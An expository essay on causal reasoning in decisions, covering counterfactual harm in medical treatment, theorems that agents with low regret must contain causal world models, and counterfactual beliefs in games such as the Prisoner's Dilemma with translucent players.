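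An agent can sometimes do better than the casino rule by combining her inclination with another measurement. Raghavan and Bareinboim's example is a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform. Each evening she uses it on her desktop or her phone. The company tracks how tired, distracted and hungry she is, and uses this to keep her online. She can't tell which of these factors matter, but when she logs in on her desktop, she sees adverts for food if she is hungry and for a streaming service if she isn't. Their model implies these chances that she stays within her limit:

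| | Streaming advert | Food advert | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the device she is inclined to use | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Lets a coin decide | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Uses the other device | 85% | 65% | 75% |

Her best policy is to log in briefly on her desktop, look at the advert, then go against her inclination if the advert is for streaming and follow her inclination if it is for food. She then succeeds 80% of the time. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that for a broad class of bandit problems, no realizable strategy does better than one of this form.

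They argue that this is more than a contextual bandit. In their simulations, an algorithm that used the inclination and the advert as context, with the first log-in on a random device, never found the best policy. But the advert means opposite things on the two devices, so she can't tell from the advert alone whether she is hungry. An ordinary algorithm could learn the policy if it also recorded which device she had used. The causal model is still useful because she can work out from it that a brief log-in is worth trying and that she needs to keep track of the device.

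### Helped and harmed

When a trial finds that 80% of patients recover with a drug and 20% without it, the shares of the four response types can still lie anywhere between these extremes:

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug harms nobody | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| The drug harms as many as possible | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In both rows, the share helped minus the share harmed is 60%, which is the drug's average effect.

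Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that the difference matters to individuals. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain. Mueller and Pearl think everyone would welcome the drug in the first case. In the second, people in mild pain would be afraid to take it, while some of those in unbearable pain would accept the risk for a chance of being saved. But a patient who can't tell how the drug would affect her survival has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes it. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take the drug in both cases.

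Mueller and Pearl also show that data on what people choose for themselves can help reveal how many people a treatment harms. In their main example, 49% of patients in a trial survive with a drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. In a later survey of patients who choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive in both groups.

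The calculation from the casino gives the survival rates for each inclination:

| | Inclined to take it: with drug | Without | Inclined to avoid it: with drug | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 27% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Men | 70% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The drug harms no women and saves 28% of them. It saves 49% of men (70% of the 70% who want it) and kills 21% (70% of the 30% who don't). We can also tell that it must harm some men because 70% survive when they choose for themselves, which is more than if they all took the drug or all avoided it.

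In this example the data determine the shares exactly because, for each inclination, the outcome of one of the two acts is certain. Usually the data give only a range. Dawid and Senn construct another survey for the same trial, and together the survey and trial show only that the drug harms between 0% and 12% of patients.

### Should harm count in the decision?

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor should treat a patient if treatment raises the chance of recovery for people like her, and should ignore what would have happened otherwise. They give four reasons.

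They doubt that there is usually any fact about how a patient would have fared under the other act. If recovery depends partly on chance, or on events after the treatment, she may have no response type. Even if everything is determined in advance, the doctor lacks the information to predict how she would have fared.

Dawid and Senn also think the necessary data almost never exist. To combine a trial with a survey, we have to assume that the people in both are alike, including in what they would choose. They mention an arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical designs, but their patients differed at the start, and the results for patients who took lumiracoxib differed too. Mueller and Pearl accept that clinical experts rarely make such an assumption, and say that more elaborate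 methods are needed to correct for the differences.

Dawid and Senn's third complaint is that it is unclear how a doctor should use the shares of helped and harmed patients. In the example, an ordinary rule is enough if she can ask a man whether he wants the drug. She treats only the men who want it, and 70% survive. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud defend a more general version of this point. They show that a counterfactual analysis and one based only on experiments always agree on whether a treatment does harm. Among the men in the example, the harm that Mueller and Pearl infer is also visible as a group who do worse on average with the drug.

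The last complaint is ethical. Suppose the doctor doesn't know what a male patient would choose, and treats him only if the chance of helping him is more than three times the chance of harming him. Since 49% is less than three times 21%, she withholds the drug. If she did this for every man, 21% would survive instead of 49%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), an earlier paper by Sarvet and Stensrud, likewise warns that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives weight to counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths.

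That argument is decisive for anyone who thinks only the number of survivors matters. But an agent who cares about what would have happened under other acts can coherently disagree, because her preferences can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She might think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to let a patient die when she could have saved him. Dawid and Senn show how many lives are lost by acting on this belief, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the belief justifies those deaths.

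### When the hidden shares change the choice

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) shows how the two positions are related. Mueller and Pearl's approach, with a number λ for how averse the doctor is to causing harm, has her treat if

average effect − λ × P(harmed) > 0

and Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case where λ is zero. In the example with recovery rates of 80% and 20%, the drug harms at most 20% of patients. She should therefore treat if λ is below 0.6/0.2 = 3, even if she has no idea how many it harms. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) calculates the limit in this way, dividing the average effect by the largest possible share of harmed patients. If λ is 4, the hidden shares matter. Treating is worth 0.6 more than not treating if the drug harms nobody, but 0.2 less if it harms 20%.

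More generally, let D be how much better it is to treat a patient of a given type than not to treat her. We can replace one patient who always recovers and one who never does with one who is helped and one who is harmed, and the trial's results will stay the same. So the hidden shares can affect the choice only if

D(helped) + D(harmed) ≠ D(always recovers) + D(never recovers)

The table applies this test to four utility functions. In each, recovery is worth 1.

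| What the doctor cares about | Helped | Harmed | Always recovers | Never recovers | Can the shares matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Recovery, less 0.1 for side effects | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Recovery, less 0.5 for regret if the other act would have been better | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Recovery, less 4 if treatment causes the harm | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

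The doctor who feels regret cares about counterfactuals, but she doesn't need to know the hidden shares. She feels equal regret over withholding a drug that would have helped and giving one that harmed, so the two cancel out. The shares matter to the last doctor because she penalises only the harm that treatment causes. If she also subtracted 4 whenever she withheld a drug that would have worked, the shares would no longer matter. Critics of Mueller and Pearl object to penalising only the harm from treatment, because this assumes that withholding treatment is the default.

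A doctor who cares only about recovery may still want to know what share of patients a drug harms when she decides whether to fund research on a diagnostic test. If the drug harms nobody, treating everyone leads to 80% recovery, and no test could improve on that. If it harms 20%, a test that perfectly identified those patients would raise the recovery rate to 100%. Mueller and Pearl make a similar point about the men in their example, where identifying those whom the drug would kill could raise survival from 49% to 70%. Once such a test exists, though, the doctor needs to know only how well patients with each result do with and without the drug, which an ordinary trial can measure.

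## Whether successful agents rely on causal knowledge

An agent might choose well through habit or training, without thinking about causes. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's regret stays low (its expected utility stays close to the best possible) across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, anyone who knows its goal can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. The result holds however the agent was built or trained.

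Given an agent's coherent preferences, we can use Savage's theorem, or Halpern and Piermont's, to derive what the agent believes, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and Everitt instead use an agent's success to derive what its environment is actually like.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

For example, suppose air pressure is low on 20% of days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others, so it rains on 24% of days overall. The walker with the umbrella can't see the sky or a barometer. With the same utilities as before, she does best to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and we assume she always makes the best choice.

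We know her utilities but nothing about the weather. We tell her that with probability q something will force the pressure down, and that otherwise something will prevent rain. She knows q but not which of the two will happen. If q is 0 she leaves the umbrella, and if q is 1 she takes it. The chance of rain is q × P(rain | do(low pressure)). We find that she switches at q = 0.25. Given her utilities, the chance of rain must be 20% at that point, so P(rain | do(low pressure)) is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

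We can then ask her about other changes in the same way. When a change would leave rain unlikely, we mix it with one that makes rain certain.

| Change, with probability q | Otherwise | She switches at | Implied chance of rain after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure forced low | no rain | q = 0.25 | 80% |
| Pressure forced to normal | certain rain | q = 0.89 | 10% |
| Barometer needle forced down | no rain | q = 0.83 | 24% |
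| Barometer needle forced to normal | no rain | q = 0.83 | 24% |
| Nothing changed | no rain | q = 0.83 | 24% |

Her choices imply that pressure affects rain and the needle doesn't, although we never asked her about causes. We can also work out how often pressure is low. If it is low on a share x of days, then 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.24, so x is 20%. Richens and Everitt's general procedure works backwards like this, from the direct causes of the agent's utility to the causes of those causes.

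The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's act does not affect anything else that matters to its utility, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment. If the walker didn't mind getting wet, she would always leave the umbrella, and her choices would tell us nothing.
- The variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
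- The agent copes with changes to every one of these variables, and with random mixtures of changes. A change may fix a variable's value, shift it or reverse it, but may not depend on other variables.

Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where a factor changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and the agent cares only about the average. The procedure also recovers only the variables that influence the agent's utility. These would include a barometer that the walker consulted before choosing, since it would influence her utility through her choice.

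### How the error depends on regret

An imperfect walker might switch a little too early or too late. Near the threshold, each percentage point in the chance of rain changes the difference between her options by 0.1. If her regret never exceeds 0.1, she switches when the chance of rain is somewhere between 19% and 21%, and we would estimate P(rain | do(low pressure)) at between 0.76 and 0.84. If her regret can reach 0.2, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. The largest error roughly doubles, and Richens and Everitt prove that in general their bound on the error grows in proportion to regret while regret is small. These errors may make weak causal links impossible to detect. If we allowed a regret of 2, she could take her umbrella every day without knowing anything about the weather.

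The paper also proves the converse. An agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret, and its regret grows in proportion to the errors in the model. An accurate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for adapting to all these changes.

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational probabilities almost never determine all the effects of interventions. The result adds that the best choices under all these changes almost always determine those effects.

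### What the agent has to contain

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that "world model" suggests a part of the agent's mind that it consults when it decides, whereas the theorem is only about behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem similarly does not show that an agent calculates utilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

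Another objection in the post is that the agent is told about each change, whereas real agents have to detect changes with their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect a change itself still needs all the knowledge it would need if it were told.

A third limitation is that we must know what the agent wants. Suppose the walker switches at q = 0.5 when we ask about low pressure. If a dry walk with an umbrella is worth 8 to her, she acts as if low pressure brings a 40% chance of rain. If it is worth only 6, she takes the umbrella only when rain is more than 40% likely, so the same switching point implies an 80% chance. *Math for AI safety* points out that behaviour can't determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

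### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many different goals in a fixed environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, and each act leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

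We can learn what an agent knows about a single step by having it choose between goals for a sequence of steps. Suppose a robot's attempts to loosen a bolt succeed 70% of the time. It will make ten attempts, and we tighten the bolt again after each success. Before starting, it must press the left button to aim for at most k successes or the right button to aim for more than k. A competent robot presses right when k is 6, because the probability of more than six successes is 65%. It presses left when k is 7, because the probability of at most seven successes is 62%. From this switch, we can infer that the success rate is about 70%, and with more attempts we could estimate it more precisely.

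Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some act, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.08 if δ is 20% and 0.22 if δ is 90%. With n = 10,001, it is at most 0.02 even if δ is 90%. So an agent that sometimes achieves very long goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if it usually fails.

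The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after they act. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy for such goals cannot be used to bound any of the probabilities. Intuitively, someone choosing once between two acts needs to know only which is better, not how likely either is to succeed.

The method was tested on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five acts. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell as n increased, at about the rate in the formula.

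An agent needs less causal knowledge to adapt to new goals than to new environments. To plan, it may need to predict the next hour's air pressure and barometer reading from the current ones. It can do this without knowing which affects the other at any given moment. The direction of causation does matter, however, if someone tampers with the barometer.

### Extensions and limits of the theorems

Later work has relaxed many of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose acts affect their environment, such as doctors treating patients. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. An agent therefore can't avoid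 learning about its environment by randomising, though the model we can recover from a random policy is less accurate.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, rather than on every goal. When the agent sees only part of its environment, its bets on whether something will happen show only which outcome it treats as more likely. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between such a bet and lotteries with different known odds, much as we earlier used an urn of red balls to find the walker's probability of rain.

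Nayebi also proves that these methods do not in general recover counterfactual probabilities. A doctor could perform perfectly on all the test goals without knowing how many patients a treatment helps and how many it harms.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the 2025 theorem's conditions. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, never randomises and looks only at its current state, no limit below 100% on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since it may know the transitions it relies on and be wrong about the rest. However, their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability of each transition, so the tester must already know those probabilities.

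### The case for learning by acting

In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because an agent can respond directly to the world and use the world itself as the model. An agent that experiments can learn the effects of its acts without knowing why they occur, as our doctor can with a randomised trial. The trial gives her causal knowledge, but only about her own acts in present conditions.

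Its results may no longer hold if conditions change. In the earlier example, the infection clears in 82% of patients with the drug and 18% without it. The drug might restore appetite, with eating well clearing the infection in 90% of cases, or it might attack the infection directly, with appetite making no difference. Suppose the doctor then moves to a ward where every patient already receives something else that restores appetite. Treatment still subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome.

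| | Old ward: treat | Old ward: do not treat | New ward: treat | New ward: do not treat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug restores appetite | **0.72** | 0.18 | 0.80 | **0.90** |
| Drug attacks the infection | **0.72** | 0.18 | **0.72** | 0.18 |

She can't determine which row is right from her experiments in the old ward, because she recorded only who took the drug and who recovered. If the drug works through appetite, she should stop using it in the new ward. But she wouldn't learn this from treating patients there, since 90% of them would recover, more than before. To find out, she would have to withhold the drug from some patients in the new ward.

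Someone watching her in the old ward could not predict what she would do in the new one either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives general bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's choices in a new environment, even if a world model guides those choices.

Richens and Everitt interpret their 2024 theorem as being about agents that adapt without retraining, so learning by acting does not contradict it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't experiment on them first. If she does well there from the start, she must already know something about how the treatment affects their illnesses. If she could experiment, and did well only afterwards, the causal information might have come from the experiments.

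The theorem does not show that an agent needs a causal model if its environment never changes and it has only one simple goal. The 2025 theorem does apply in a fixed environment, provided the agent has many long goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the environment works. Brooks could still reply that such agents don't need an *explicit* model, because the information might be spread across thousands of habits, one for each goal.

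### Do people treat their choices as interventions?

Psychologists have asked whether people reason about causes when they make decisions. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) suggests that when people deliberate, they imagine intervening on a simplified causal model. A patient who reasons this way in model B, where the drug does nothing, would not take her decision to use the drug as a sign that she has the mild form of the illness.

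*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reported four experiments that supported this theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind the scenario. This suggests that people do not look only at how often acts and outcomes go together, as the classical agent does in Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' description. It does not settle Newcomb's problem, because people may think of their choices as interventions even when a predictor can foresee them.

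It also matters how much of the causal model people use. Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, describe the theory as implying that people draw inferences from their choices using only the model's structure, ignoring base rates and the strength of causes. In model B, a patient can tell from the structure that the drug won't help, but not how likely she is to recover, which depends on how common the mild form is. In model A, where the drug works, she needs to know how well it works before she can decide whether it is worth the side effects.

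### Evidence from language models

Theorems about behaviour do not show how an agent reaches its choices, so some researchers have looked inside AI systems. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment on a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for board positions unlike those in its training data. This is evidence that the model used the representation to make its predictions, but its task was to predict moves, not to choose acts for their effects.

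Richens and Everitt also note that language models had scored highly on tests of causal reasoning by 2023, but researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes. A model might answer such questions correctly because it had read similar ones. A more direct test would be to give a language model the same patient records with different causal explanations, as in models A and B, and see whether its recommendation changes. Nayebi suggests that the method of comparing bets with lotteries could be used on the most advanced AI agents, since it can be repeated for any situation without assumptions about how the environment changes.

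## Beliefs about how other players would respond

A player may know exactly how likely the others are to choose each act and still not know what they would do if she chose differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this can matter. Ann and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
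| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will cooperate. If she thinks he would still cooperate if she defected, she expects to gain 1 by defecting. If she thinks he would then defect too, she expects to lose 1. The event "Bob cooperates" has a probability of 1 in both cases.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno quotes a 1995 remark by the game theorist Robert Aumann that in a game "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different". Yet the standard definition of a game includes only the players, their acts, the outcomes and the players' preferences, so theorists have to add to it to represent what the players believe.

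### States that include everyone's choices

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) added a set of states of the world. Each state specifies everything that any player could be uncertain about, including which act each player chooses. All players start with the same probabilities for the states, and each then receives private information. A player is *Bayes rational* if, given her information, no other act would have a higher expected payoff than the one she chooses.

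Savage's states, by contrast, must not depend on the agent's acts. Aumann explains that his own states describe the situation as an outside observer would see it. Ann is still free to choose, but neither the observer nor Bob knows what she will choose.

Aumann proved that if every player is Bayes rational in every state, their acts form a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, chance picks a combination of acts and privately suggests to each player her part in it, and nobody gains by ignoring her suggestion if the others follow theirs. One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

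| | Bob gives way | Bob keeps going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The crash has probability 0, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/3. If Ann's suggestion is to give way, Bob is equally likely to give way or keep going. Following the suggestion then gives her an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and ignoring it gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If her suggestion is to keep going, she knows Bob will give way, so she gets 7 by following it and 6 by ignoring it. Each driver expects 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium.

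The figure of 3.5 depends on an assumption about what Bob would do if Ann ignored her suggestion. In this model, Bob gives way in every state where Ann keeps going, so P(Bob gives way | Ann keeps going) is 1. If Ann used that probability, she would expect a payoff of 7 if she kept going, and would ignore any suggestion to give way. Aumann leaves the probability at 50% because, he argues, a player conditions on the information that leads to her choice, not on the choice itself. This is reasonable if Bob can't react when Ann changes her mind, but the states don't include that fact.

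Aumann called correlated equilibrium an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view. Frahm (2016) disputes this in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*.

### Board's causal version

In 2006 the economist Oliver Board added the missing information to Aumann's model. As Bonanno sets it out, the construction has four steps:

1. Keep Aumann's states and each player's probabilities for them.
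2. For every state and every act a player could take, specify the closest state in which she takes that act. This represents what would happen if she took it. If she already takes it, the closest state is the one she is in.
3. To evaluate a different act, the player goes through the states she considers possible. For each one, she finds the closest state in which she takes the new act and works out her payoff from what the others do there. She then averages these payoffs, using the probabilities of the original states.
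4. She is *causally rational* if no other act has a higher average than the act she chooses.

Suppose Ann is considering a different act b. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states she considers possible, and let s₁′, s₂′ and so on be the closest states to them in which she does b. The two definitions give b these values:

- Aumann: P(s₁)u(b, Bob's act in s₁) + P(s₂)u(b, Bob's act in s₂) + …
- Board: P(s₁)u(b, Bob's act in s₁′) + P(s₂)u(b, Bob's act in s₂′) + …

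If Ann believes that her choice has no effect on Bob's, he does the same thing in s₁′ as in s₁, in s₂′ as in s₂, and so on, so the two sums are identical. Board's theorem is that causal rationality coincides with Bayes rationality when every player believes that the others' choices are causally independent of her own. Bonanno describes this condition as necessary as well as sufficient.

Without it, the two definitions can disagree. Bonanno gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma in which Ann is mistaken about which of two states is the true one:

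| | Ann | Bob | What Bob would do if Ann defected | Ann's payoff if she defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True state | cooperates | cooperates | cooperate | 3 |
| State Ann believes in | cooperates | cooperates | defect | 1 |

Ann is causally rational to cooperate, because she expects to get 2 and thinks she would get only 1 by defecting. She is not Bayes rational, because under Aumann's definition Bob's cooperation is held fixed, so defecting would give her 3. She correctly predicts that Bob will cooperate, so playing the game won't reveal her mistake about how he would respond if she defected.

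A definition of rationality also has to specify which beliefs a player uses to compare her options. In 2004, Eduardo Zambrano proposed that she use the beliefs she *would* have if she switched. The two drivers illustrate Bonanno's objection. Suppose Ann keeps going and is sure that Bob will too, but would be sure that he was giving way if she gave way herself. Under that second belief, she gets 7 by keeping going and 6 by giving way, so she is rational by Zambrano's definition, even though she expects a crash that she could avoid by giving way.

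Board's theorem counts against the claim that classical game theory leaves out causal information altogether. The definition of Nash equilibrium already makes the causal assumption that the other players' strategies would stay the same if one player changed hers. If the players choose in separate rooms, this assumption is usually correct, and a player who knows it is correct needs no further information about how the others would respond. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' objection is stronger when players might affect each other's choices. It is also stronger when players don't know what their acts would cause in the world around them, because Board's theorem takes the payoff for each combination of acts as given.

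### The Prisoner's Dilemma under three beliefs

Ann might hold any of these beliefs about Bob:

- *Independence.* Bob's choice has nothing to do with hers.
- *Common cause.* She and Bob had the same upbringing, so they make the same choice 90% of the time, but neither choice affects the other.
- *Response.* Bob can usually tell what she has decided, and he matches it 90% of the time.

Suppose that in each case she initially thinks that she and Bob are each 50% likely to cooperate.

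| | Independence | Common cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(Bob cooperates \| Ann cooperates) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Bob cooperates \| Ann defects) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(Bob cooperates \| do(Ann cooperates)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P(Bob cooperates \| do(Ann defects)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected payoff from cooperating | 1 | 1 | **1.8** |
| Expected payoff from defecting | **2** | **2** | 1.2 |

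Ann's expected payoffs use the interventional probabilities. If Bob cooperates with probability q whatever Ann does, cooperating is worth 2q to her and defecting is worth 2q + 1, so defecting is always better by 1. If Bob responds to her choice and matches it with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so she should cooperate when m is above 75%.

The observational probabilities are the same whether the players' acts have a common cause or the other player responds to Ann's act, so Ann can't tell from them whether to cooperate. An evidential agent would cooperate in both cases. A shared signal would not help either, since Aumann points out that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gains by defecting, even if a coin toss coordinates the players' acts. As with the two drivers, this assumes that the other player would still follow his suggestion if the first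 player defected.

### Which arguments for cooperation survive

Bonanno starts by defining a choice as rational if it is the best one given the agent's preferences and beliefs. By this standard, the followers of a radio preacher who sold their homes because they expected the world to end in May 2011 acted rationally. Ann is also rational if she cooperates because she thinks Bob would respond, so anyone who calls her irrational must object to her belief.

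The usual objection is that players in such a game choose independently, so Ann can't change Bob's choice by changing her own. The philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker regard this independence as part of what it means to represent a situation by a table of acts and payoffs. Bonanno replies that a player's rationality depends on what she believes about her influence on the other player, whether or not she is right. Suppose Bob is a computer that copies whatever Ann does. Ann would do better to cooperate, but if she thinks Bob will defect regardless, it is rational for her to defect.

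Some defenders of cooperation appeal to symmetry. If Ann and Bob are identical twins with the same information, they will make the same choice. Only (2, 2) and (1, 1) can then occur, so Ann should aim for (2, 2). Critics answer that the other two outcomes are still causally possible, even if Ann is certain that they won't happen. If Bob is going to cooperate, she would get 3 by defecting. This reply works against someone who infers from similarity alone that Bob would respond to Ann's choice, but not against someone who has separate grounds for expecting a response.

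Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* defends cooperation by changing the definition of equilibrium. Each player has a probability for the other's act given each of her own, and mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. Spohn acknowledges that this seems to require an unintelligible causal loop, in which each player's act influences the other's. According to Bonanno, Spohn answers that the two decisions have a common cause and neither affects the other.

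Bonanno adds that game theorists already accept beliefs of this kind about other people. In one of Aumann's examples, a third player knows that the first two attended the same business school but doesn't know what it taught them. She can reasonably expect them to act alike even though they choose independently. Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief that Bob will do whatever she does may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

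That conclusion is right about the correlation, but it doesn't settle whether Ann should cooperate. The third player is only predicting what the other two will do, so a common cause is enough for her, but Ann is choosing one of the two correlated acts. If the correlation comes only from a common cause, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 2 under the causal rule. The argument from common causes therefore supports cooperating only under the evidential rule, whereas a player who expects a response can cooperate under either rule.

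*Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) avoids counterfactuals by modelling a player's beliefs before she decides. All her acts are still open then, and her beliefs have the form "if I take this act, the outcome will be x, and if I take that one, it will be y". This fits the view of several philosophers that a person can't predict her own choice while she is still deliberating. But Ann still needs a separate prediction about Bob for each of her acts, and a single probability that he will cooperate doesn't give her those predictions.

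### Translucent players

Players sometimes have good reason to expect a response. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion might leak. Suppose that suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 20:

| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
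| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 cooperates | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |
| Firm 1 sues | 1, −20 | −19, −19 |

Game theory usually assumes that players are *opaque*, meaning that one player's change of strategy does not affect the others' strategies. Opaque firms both sue, because suing gains 1 whatever the other firm does, and each ends up with −19. *Translucent* players believe that others may detect a change of strategy and respond to it. Suppose each firm expects the other to cooperate, but thinks that if it decided to sue, there is a 10% chance that the other would find out and sue too. Suing is then worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average and cooperating is worth 0, so both firms cooperate, and each ends up 19 better off than if both had sued. In general, they cooperate if the chance of a leak multiplied by the loss from being sued is greater than the gain from suing.

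The same can happen between individuals if someone who has decided to defect looks guilty. If Ann expects Bob to cooperate unless he detects that she is defecting, she should cooperate only if the chance of detection is above 50%. This threshold is higher than the firms' because Ann and Bob have less to lose.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) shows that this assumption can account for many patterns of behavior in experiments, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games. This is some evidence for the theory, though people could behave this way without expecting anyone to detect their choices.

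### Common counterfactual belief of rationality

Halpern and Pass ask which strategies translucent players could choose if they all take each other to be rational. Their answer uses *common counterfactual belief of rationality*, which has infinitely many conditions:

1. Every player is rational, given what she believes would happen if she switched strategies.
2. Every player believes that the others are rational and would still be rational if she switched.
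3. Every player believes that the others also meet condition 2, and would still meet it if she switched.
4. The conditions continue in this way without end.

A player does not have to believe that *she* would still be rational if she switched strategies, because that would require every one of her strategies to be rational.

Halpern and Pass proved that the strategies consistent with common counterfactual belief of rationality are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy is *minimax dominated* if the player has another strategy whose worst possible payoff is higher than the first strategy's best possible payoff. We remove all such strategies for every player, check whether this makes any others minimax dominated, and repeat until there are none left to remove.

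A player's beliefs about how the others would respond can justify a strategy if and only if it is not minimax dominated. She can justify such a strategy by believing that the others will do what is best for her if she sticks to it and what is worst for her if she switches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so cooperating is not minimax dominated.

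If players believe instead that the others' strategies and beliefs would stay the same, the conditions allow only *rationalizable* strategies, which a player can defend as best replies to others who are also choosing best replies. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not rationalizable.

Translucency does not justify every strategy. In another of Halpern and Pass's games, two players each announce a whole number, here from 1 to 4. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields exactly 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so 1 is minimax dominated. Once both players have ruled out 1, announcing 2 yields at most 2 and any higher number at least 2.5. The same reasoning then eliminates 3, so both players announce 4.

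Suppose both players announce 2, and each believes that if she announced more, the other would drop to 1 and leave her with 1.5. Halpern and Pass show that ordinary common belief in rationality allows this, because it concerns only the strategies that players actually choose. Common counterfactual belief in rationality rules it out, because dropping to 1 would never be rational. It does allow the firms' threat, since a firm that knows the other is suing loses 19 by suing back and 20 by cooperating. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) makes the stronger assumption that all players are rational in every possible world. It likewise notes that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that players would still be rational if they made different decisions.

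These conditions allow a player to be wrong about how the others would respond. If both firms cooperate because they fear a leak, neither finds out whether a decision to sue would have leaked.

### Is it still the same game?

A critic can object that these beliefs change the game. If one firm may learn what the other has decided and then reconsider, the firms are not choosing simultaneously. The critic would add the leaks and responses to the rules and analyse the larger game by ordinary methods, without special beliefs about what would happen if a player switched.

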